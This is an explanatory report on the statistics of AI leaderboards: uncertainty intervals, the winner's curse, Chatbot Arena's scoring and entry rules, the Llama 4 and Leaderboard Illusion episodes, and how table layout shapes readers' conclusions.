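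One of these was SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software tasks. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 268 of the tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and re-ranked all 173 models on each draw. They drew fewer than 500 tasks to try to avoid the ordinary bootstrap's trouble with ties. They measured how much higher each draw's winner scored on that draw than on the full test, then scaled the result to the size of the full test. This correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

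The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. It cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. None of these benchmarks measures safety, but the same selection effect applies to any table sorted by a noisy score, and keeping the prompts private doesn't prevent it.

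Xu and colleagues also group models into tiers. A model joins the current tier if its rank interval and those of all the models already in the tier have at least one rank in common. On SWE-bench Verified, this rule put 13 models in the top tier. Tiers are easy to read but can hide differences that the data support. The intervals for Alder (1–2), Cedar (1–3) and Birch (2–3) all include rank 2, so the rule would put them in one tier, even though Alder is clearly better than Birch. A list of possible winners would leave out Birch because its interval doesn't include rank 1.

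### What the intervals leave out

All these intervals describe one source of error, which is chance in which prompts were on the test and how the model answered them. More prompts will narrow the intervals but won't correct the judge's errors. If a judge with the same error rates as FAR.AI's (2.3% false alarms and 23.6% misses) had graded Alder, the reported 3.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.8%, well below Alder's interval of 2.4% to 4.8%.

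The same errors would turn Cedar's 4.4% into 2.8% and Birch's 6.0% into 5.0%, so the order would stay the same. But if the judge wrongly flagged one percentage point more of Cedar's safe answers than of Alder's, that alone could explain Alder's lead.

The choice of prompts is a larger problem, because the formulas assume a random sample and few benchmarks have one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose test items, and 7.0% used it alone. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data were easy to get. Nobody has a list of all harmful requests to sample from, so a safety benchmark's interval applies only to requests like the ones its makers thought of.

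The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, so its intervals are wider, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A procurement officer needs generalized accuracy, because people at the benefits office will ask the model different questions from those in the benchmark.

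NIST also tested a way to narrow the wider intervals, using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The resulting accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but more precise. The method relies on more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

No formula can be used to calculate the uncertainty about a risk that the test omits. If a leaderboard has no prompts about manipulation, its data are compatible with any failure rate on manipulation from 0% to 100%, even if the interval around the overall score is narrow.

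### What developers and benchmark makers report

Most benchmark papers state no uncertainty when they compare models. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that remained. They found that 16.0% of these used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare models. The exact figure is uncertain because experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers research papers rather than public leaderboards, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Still, leaderboards often reuse these benchmarks, and an operator who copies a bare percentage from a paper can't show readers how precise it is.

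Developers who publish error bars often don't say what the bars mean. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, collected examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Google DeepMind reported the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. Scale AI labeled the margins on its full leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic wrote that it had computed its error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. Arawjo found 95% intervals only in a report from the testing group METR, where the bars were too faint to see easily.

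The label matters because a bar of one standard error on each side is about half as long as a 95% interval and contains the true value only about 68% of the time. In the invented example, such bars would run from 3.8% to 5.0% for Cedar and from 5.2% to 6.8% for Birch. They don't touch, so the chart would seem to show that Cedar is safer, although the interval for the difference includes zero. With 95% bars, readers could make the opposite mistake, because the bars for Alder and Birch overlap even though the difference between the two models is established. Readers misjudge even well-labelled bars, so an operator who wants to show that two models differ should publish the interval for the difference.

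Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions and, where questions are related, the number of groups. He also suggests a second table showing the differences between pairs of models, with their intervals and correlations. A leaderboard of 50 models would have 1,225 pairs, so most operators would do better to print a rank interval on each row and offer the prompt-level results as a download.

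### Official guidance in 2026

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and NIST took comments until 31 March. The guide is mainly for technical staff who run tests, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends that evaluators state their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. It accepts either confidence intervals or standard errors. One operator could therefore print Alder's result as 3.6% ± 0.6, using the standard error, and another as 3.6% ± 1.2, using a confidence interval. Both would be following the guide, so readers would need a label to tell which measure was used.

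In July, NAAIMES published a second guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is a network of government AI bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide tells outside evaluators to consider whether a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

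This guide doesn't cover much of what safety leaderboards do. It leaves out red-teaming (including automated tests of refusals), tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. The guide is easy to extend to a fixed list of harmful prompts, because sampling error works the same way whether a prompt tests a model's knowledge of chemistry or its refusal to share that knowledge.

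Uncertainty is harder to estimate for red-teaming contests. Attackers choose each attempt after seeing how the last one went, and they copy what works, so their attempts are neither random nor independent. In the month-long contest with more than 2 million chats and a success rate of about 3%, the simple formula would give a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, which is far too small because a few skilled attackers could have produced many of the successes. Grouping the attempts by attacker would give a more realistic margin of error, and running the contest again with different people would be an even better check.

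## How Chatbot Arena ranks models and admits entries

Chatbot Arena's main ranking shows which answers people prefer, which is weak evidence about safety. Its rules still matter here because outside researchers have examined them in unusual detail, and because the company that runs Arena now also publishes the Alignment Index and a safety ranking for agents. Some of the ways a developer can raise a model's rank on Arena without improving the model would also work on a safety leaderboard.

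### From votes to scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that Arena's users can vote for either of two anonymous answers or declare a tie, and that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names keeps people from voting for a brand.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving every model a score and predicting each vote from the gap between two scores:

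chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A computer then finds the scores that make the votes people actually cast as likely as possible. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings that sets the scale:

| A's lead over B | A's expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A model that leads by 10 points would therefore lose 49 of every 100 votes against the runner-up.

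Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Arena fixed the scale by giving Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, a score of 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Arena counted each tie as one win and one loss for each model, and each decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model.

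The formula can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for this to work. The votes have to be an unbiased sample of how each model performs, the kinds of prompts have to stay the same over time, and a chain of comparisons has to connect every model to every other.

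Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess instead. Elo changes both players' scores after every game:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the operator chooses K. Beating an equal opponent adds 16 points with a K of 32, but only 2 with a K of 4. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that rankings can depend on such settings, so two operators could rank models differently from the same votes. Elo also gives recent games more influence. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, points out that Elo assumes a player's strength changes over time. This assumption suits chess players, but a fixed version of an AI model stays the same. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter and there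 is no K to choose.

### From scores to ranks

Arena reports a confidence interval with each score. Until November 2025, it also used the intervals to assign ranks:

rank = 1 + number of models whose lower bound is above this model's upper bound

Several models could share a rank under this rule. Arena now gives every model its own rank, based on the score alone, and shows a rank interval, or "rank spread", next to it. The best rank in the spread comes from the old formula. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above this model's lower bound. Here is how both rules would treat Alder, Cedar and Birch if they had these invented Arena scores:

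| Invented model | Score | Interval | Old rank | New rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Cedar | 1,492 | 1,484–1,500 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Birch | 1,480 | 1,473–1,487 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |

The old rule let Cedar's developer advertise a tie for first place, and it let Birch's developer claim second place even though two models scored higher than Birch. The new rule prevents these claims, but people who read only the rank column can no longer see that Alder and Cedar are too close to separate.

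Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this doesn't follow from its formulas. Alder's and Birch's rank spreads both include second place, yet Alder's whole score interval is above Birch's. The score intervals are a better guide, though overlapping intervals don't prove a tie.

In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to votes on less common matchups, because new and retired models have fewer votes than the rest. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this widened the confidence intervals and created more ties. The scores became a little less precise, but they depend less on which models Arena chose to show most often.

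### Adjusting for style

In August 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above Claude models that they found more capable. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes. The team added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

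The regression then predicts each vote from two things, the gap between the models' strengths and the gap between the answers' styles:

prediction = (A's strength − B's strength) + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × list difference + …

If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, c₁ absorbs that advantage and the strength scores no longer include it. LMSYS measured length differences relative to the total:

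length difference = (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists.

| Model | Rank change, all prompts | Rank change, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
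| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

These movements are large given that no new votes were cast, but the adjusted order is not necessarily the right one. Step-by-step answers are longer and more likely to be correct, so the regression may treat some of their quality as style. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would be needed to separate quality from style.

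Arena has since made similar adjustments for emotional tone and for two biases it found in a new source of votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers.

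LMSYS also suggested that the regression could include words typical of refusals. This would stop a cautious model from losing rank for refusing, but it would also remove the penalty for needless refusals. An operator who makes this adjustment is treating refusal as a matter of style, which many users would dispute.

### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find it better than the models below it. The entry turned out to be Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and which differed from the version people could download.

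Arena said in a statement that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules.

People preferred the experimental version's answers, and the score was probably a fair measure of that version. The mistake, which required no fake votes, came from attaching the score to a name that most readers took to mean a different model.

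### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena that covered 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model less often than competitors' models.

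To find unreleased models, the team collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The method is imperfect because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The team found 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Developers could see the private results and choose which variant to release, and the others' scores never appeared on the leaderboard.

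The audit also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Developers that run their own models receive every prompt sent to them, so each appearance gives them data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

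To test whether this data is valuable, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
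| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. The training seems to have made the model better at Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable. It may have helped partly because some Arena prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Arena had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models (whose makers also release materials such as the training code) and 80% of proprietary ones. The lack of notice seems a more serious problem than the slightly higher rates for open models.

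Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain if users' prompts change. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues gradually shifted the prompts from one task to another. Removing one model halfway through produced a completely different final ranking, because its old results still counted but it was never tested on the new prompts. On Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. How much this distorted the real leaderboard is unknown, since the simulated models had unusually different strengths on the two tasks.

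### How choosing the best variant inflates a score

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 8 points, the published score will be about 12 points too high on average. This is the winner's curse again, but here the developer creates it deliberately and readers can't see the other nine entries.

| Identical variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
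|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 points |
| 5 | 9 points |
| 10 | 12 points |
| 27 | 16 points |
| 50 | 18 points |

The first few extra variants inflate a score the most. A limit of five variants would still allow half the inflation that 50 would.

A 12-point advantage adds less than two percentage points to a model's share of votes, but it can raise its rank by several places. Singh and colleagues showed this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

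They also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The intervals for the two scores overlap, but the 38-point gap is a little larger than chance would easily explain, so voters may really have preferred one version.

Real variants usually differ in true strength, so only part of the gain is luck. If ten variants' true strengths vary by about 8 points, and the standard error is also 8, the best score will average 17 points above the typical variant's strength. About half of that is a real advantage with Arena's voters and will last, but the rest is luck and will fade as new votes come in.

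### Arena's reply

Arena disputed several of the paper's claims. It answered the first version, some of whose figures Singh and colleagues later revised.

Arena said that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would inflate a score by only about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. The first version of the paper had put the gain at about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, objects that this simulation drew scores from a bell curve without using the Bradley–Terry model, so the spread the researchers chose determined the result. The revised simulation uses the model and gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten.

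Much of this disagreement comes from simulating different situations. In its note, Arena considers identical variants, where all the gain is luck. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible only if the variants differ or have very few votes. Arena argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want. The experience with Maverick suggests that a version chosen to please those voters can disappoint other people.

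Arena is right that fresh votes correct an inflated score, but the correction is slow. If a score is 12 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the operator keeps those votes in the calculation, it will still be about 7 points too high after another 2,000. Reducing the error to 2 points would take 15,000 new votes in all. Most news coverage of a model appears in its first days, when the error is largest.

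Arena made five other objections:

- **Identical copies.** The two Aya scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from ordinary noise.
- **Open models' share of the data.** The paper gave open-source models 8.8%, while Arena's own figures gave open models 40.9%. The paper counts open-weight models such as Llama separately. Adding its two revised figures, 8.9% and 29.7%, gives 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree.
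- **Favouritism.** Any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena did not dispute the count of 27 for Meta.
- **A hidden policy.** Arena had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording left this unclear.
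- **The value of Arena's data.** ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there isn't a gain in human votes. This is a fair criticism of the size of the effect. ArenaHard's rankings match Arena's closely, though, so some of the gain would probably carry over.

Arena also said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies tend to have several of these models. Attracting visitors is a legitimate goal for a website, but this practice gives developers that are already ahead more data for improving their models.

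### How the entry rules changed

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said it would mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer could still test up to ten variants without getting the label. In September, Arena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for every model it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. The new rule requires "enough" fresh votes but does not specify a number.

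Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, adopts some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations but not the two about private testing:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
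| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than others |
| Show the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy responds most directly to the Llama 4 episode. A developer can get a score at launch for a model that is available early on Arena, but it must confirm in writing that this is the version it will release and commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

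Arena treats public models more strictly than unreleased ones. Once it starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Applying the same rule to unreleased models would end selective publication of scores, but some developers might then stop submitting models before release.

Leaving out the early votes is a better remedy than adding labels, because labels leave the inflated score in the table. Arena could do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Doing the same for every model that had private tests would stop lucky early votes from inflating the chosen variant's score, but the confidence interval would be wider for the first few weeks.

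### How few votes decide first place

Even with perfect entry rules, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In an older dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

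Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the team estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models and removed the most influential ones. They then recalculated all the scores to confirm every change in order that they reported. This method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

In the two votes, the version of GPT-4 in second place had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, or 19 times as much. One careless vote for a very weak model can therefore offset many votes for its stronger opponent.

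| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Total results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 | 3,355 |

The basketball result shows that this also happens outside AI. In any ranking of this kind, a small change can make two close competitors swap places. MT-bench held up much better, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, though it also compared only six models. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that reveal little about the models, and checking the quality of votes.

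Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested adding and reversing votes as well as removing them. On the same number of Arena votes, they could change the top-ranked model by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. They needed more removals than Huang and colleagues did, possibly because the two teams treated ties differently.

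A stricter test required a lower-ranked model to overtake its rival by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took 13 times as many changes. Between 22nd and 23rd place, for example, it took 19 removals instead of two. Those 19 votes are still only 0.03% of the total, so intervals help but don't guarantee stability.

These results describe the worst case, in which someone picks the votes that matter most. Thirty random changes barely affected the order of the models. Even 30 chosen reversals left Kendall's tau at about 0.985, where 1 means an identical order. Readers can therefore trust the broad order of the table while giving little weight to a one-place difference.

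Deleting a model had a much larger effect than deleting a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena keeps the old votes when it retires a model, so retirement alone shouldn't cause such shifts, but deleting the retired model's results probably would.

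The same sensitivity makes a vote-based leaderboard a target for people who want to promote a model. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks. Arena limits how often people can vote, screens out bots and removes votes from users with unusual patterns. It also discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. Those votes made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much manipulation gets past these measures.

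Operators of a safety leaderboard that uses a judge model can run a similar check by counting how many verdicts would have to change to alter the ranking. Alder leads Cedar by eight failures on the original safety test, so nine changed verdicts out of 2,000 would put Cedar first.

### Entry rules for safety rankings

Private retests are at least as easy to arrange on a safety benchmark as on Arena. A developer could test several equally safe variants on separate sets of prompts and publish only the luckiest result. If the prompts are public, the developer can do this without the operator's help. An operator can prevent this by running the official test itself, on prompts the developer has not seen, and publishing the result whatever it is.

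A safety leaderboard should allow private tests, because a developer who learns about a dangerous failure before release can fix it. Arena sends developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models. If a safety leaderboard did this with its ranking prompts, developers could train their models on the test. The operator should therefore keep private testing separate from the ranking. It could use one set of prompts for private feedback and another for the published score, and state how many variants of each model it tested.

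Withdrawn results matter more in a safety ranking than in a ranking of chat quality because readers may miss a warning, not just a recommendation, about a model that could still be on sale. Listing the model as "tested, result withheld by the developer" would prompt buyers to ask why, without revealing anything dangerous.

The mismatch that misled readers about Llama 4 could also occur on a safety leaderboard. A developer could submit a version that refuses more than the product does, or turn on a filter that most customers never get. Arena's agent safety ranking has so far avoided much of this risk by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and check. With a closed model, the operator sees only what the developer's service returns, and the developer can change that service after the test. The best protection is to buy access through an ordinary customer account, record the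 version and date, and repeat part of the test later.

The last problem is Arena's commercial interests. Arena began as an academic project, but it raised $150 million in January 2026 and a larger amount in a later round. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a note for investors, reports that Arena sells evaluation services based on the same votes as its public rankings. Developers are obvious customers for these services. In its changelog, Arena now explains scoring changes to "the community and our customers".

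An operator that depends on developers' money has a reason to avoid rules they dislike, such as a ban on withdrawing bad results. None of the audits shows that a payment has changed a rank, and charging for tests may be the only way to fund good ones. Published votes and open code, both of which Arena provides in part, let outsiders check how ranks are calculated, but they don't reveal which tests a developer asked the operator to keep private. The operator of a safety leaderboard should therefore also name the developers that pay it and say what they receive.

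## How the layout of a table changes what readers conclude

A leaderboard operator with sound scores and fair entry rules still has to decide whether to sort the models by score or by name, whether to number the rows, whether to show scores as bars or numbers, and whether to show the uncertainty. Researchers have tested how most of these choices affect readers, but with colleges, hospitals, elections and invented science rather than AI models.

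### Order and rank numbers

Some of the best evidence on how rank numbers affect choices comes from American college applications. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) found that rising one place in the U.S. News college rankings brought in about 1% more applications. Better colleges tend to rank higher and would attract more applicants anyway, so the study used changes in the ranking formula to separate the effect of rank from that of quality. A new formula can move a college up or down when nothing about the college has changed.

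Rankings had no effect on applications where U.S. News listed colleges alphabetically. Readers of those lists still had data on quality and an explanation of the method, so they could have worked out an order, but apparently few did. The comparison was not randomised, however. U.S. News ranks the leading colleges and lists the rest alphabetically, and applicants to less prestigious colleges may care less about rankings in any format.

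If the same holds for AI models, sorting them by name and removing the rank numbers would make readers respond less to the scores. That would help with Alder and Cedar, whose order is uncertain, but it would be a drawback in Arena's agent safety ranking, where the best and worst models are far apart and readers should respond to the difference.

Alphabetical order isn't neutral either, because some model has to be in the top row. In *Being in the Right Place*, Novarese and Wilson (2013) randomised the order of new economics papers in email alerts and tracked which ones economists downloaded. Economists chose the top paper disproportionately often. Novarese and Wilson tested whether this was because readers take a high position as a sign of quality, and rejected that explanation. A note saying "listed alphabetically" may therefore not remove the advantage. In the invented example, Alder would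 get that advantage because of its name. Shuffling the rows for each visitor would spread the advantage across the models, but it would make the table harder to cite.

### Cut-offs and list length

*The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) reports six studies showing that people mentally divide long ranked lists into round-number groups, such as the top 10 and top 25, and exaggerate the differences between items on either side of a border. Moving from 11th to 10th impressed them more than moving from 10th to 9th.

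Real applicants seem to do this too. The two researchers obtained three years of data on almost half a million people who took the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, and used where people sent their scores as a sign of where they were applying. According to the University of Chicago's *Colleges pay attention* (2013), changes in rank best predicted a rise in applications when a school crossed one of these borders, for instance by moving from 12th to 10th.

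A page break can have a similar effect. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*, studied U.S. News rankings from 2004 to 2013, when the first page of the printed list always ended at or just before rank 50. Applications dropped by 2–6% when a college fell out of the top 50, although the quality score printed beside the rank showed no matching drop. Fifty is a round number, which could also explain the drop in applications. But that drop was larger in the earlier years, when more people used the printed guide, which points to the page break. Meyer and colleagues also looked for drops at ranks 10 and 100, and found only weaker evidence of one at 100.

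When an AI leaderboard shows ten rows and hides the rest behind a button, the model in 11th place may get far less attention than its score warrants. An operator could reduce this effect by placing the cutoff at a large gap in the scores rather than after a fixed number of rows.

The length of the list also matters. Barnea, Moon and Silverman (2026) found that people prefer an option ranked third out of 12 to one ranked sixth out of 24, although both are in the top quarter. Some preferred the option on the shorter list even when its relative position was worse. The preference appeared among people with managerial experience judging job candidates and in a real choice between pens, according to Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* (2026). Readers seem to count the options above an item and neglect those below it.

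NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* describes ten experiments whose results seem to conflict with those of Barnea and colleagues, but the methods differed. The ten experiments kept an item's rank the same and lengthened the list, so the item had beaten more rivals, whereas Barnea and colleagues kept its relative position the same. In one of the ten, a bakery sold more of its number-one pastry when the list of best-sellers was longer, although total pastry sales did not change. Together, the results suggest that readers notice the length of a list but don't allow for it enough.

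A developer can exploit this by quoting a rank from a filtered table. "Third among open-weight models" will probably impress buyers more than "sixth overall", even if the model beats twice as many competitors in the full table. Leaderboards can counter this by printing how many models each one beats or by using percentiles. Bocconi University reports that managers who saw percentiles instead of ranks no longer preferred the employee from the shorter list. Like a rank, however, a percentile can't show whether the differences between models are real.

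### How experts misread error bars

Error bars are hard to read, even though they seem the obvious way to show whether a difference is real. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited people who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to a website, where they had to move two averages with error bars until the difference was just statistically significant at the 5% level. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about the task. Many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors, which need different rules.

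Two 95% intervals can overlap more than most people expect and still show a statistically significant difference. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, explains that the p-value is about 0.01 when the intervals just touch, and reaches 0.05 when they overlap by about half the length of one arm (the part on one side of the average). When two bars showing one standard error just touch, however, the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence of any difference.

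The rule gives the right answer for the invented models. The intervals for Alder and Birch overlap by about 0.3 points, which is less than half an arm (about 0.65 points), so the difference is significant. But few readers will know the rule, and it doesn't account for the luck that models share when they answer the same prompts.

People also struggle to interpret intervals described in words. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* describes a survey by Hoekstra and colleagues of 442 first-year students, 34 master's students and 118 psychology researchers in the Netherlands. The respondents read that a fictional professor had found a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, then judged six statements about what this meant, all of them false. On average, they endorsed more than half of the statements.

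Error bars can still be useful despite both results, because a reader who defines a confidence interval incorrectly can still see that a wide one calls for caution. But an operator shouldn't expect readers to work out from a column of error bars which models differ, even if most readers are researchers.

### Bars, dots and margins in text

Bar charts can also mislead readers. In 2012, psychologists George Newman and Brian Scholl showed that when people see an average drawn as a bar, they think values inside the bar are likelier than values the same distance above its top. This "within-the-bar bias," as they called it, has no statistical basis, because the bar's fill doesn't show how the values are distributed.

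In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) tested whether the bias also affects judgements about uncertain estimates, and whether other charts avoid it. They recruited 240 people online for three experiments, and each person saw 36 charts.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw one estimate, such as a candidate's support in a poll, with a 95% margin of error. A red dot marked a possible election result. People who saw bar charts rated dots below the top of the bar as more likely than dots above it. This did not happen with three symmetrical designs: a box plot, a violin plot (a shape that is widest at the most likely values) and a gradient plot (a block of colour that fades towards unlikely values).

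On a safety leaderboard, the direction of this bias would depend on whether the bar shows failures or successes. A bar for Alder's 3.6% failure rate would lead readers to think the true rate is more likely to be 3% than 4.2%. A bar for its 96.4% success rate would lead them to think 95.8% is more likely than 97%, which is equivalent to thinking a 4.2% failure rate is more likely than 3%. The first chart would therefore make the model seem safer than the second would, although both show the same result.

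The second experiment suggests that printing a margin of error on a leaderboard is less effective than drawing it. All 48 participants saw a bar chart and read about a possible result. Half saw error bars, and half saw only a written margin of error. Asked whether the real result would be above or below the possible one, participants gave answers that followed the poll 91.6% of the time with error bars and 62.2% with the written margin. Yet those without error bars were more confident, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.9.

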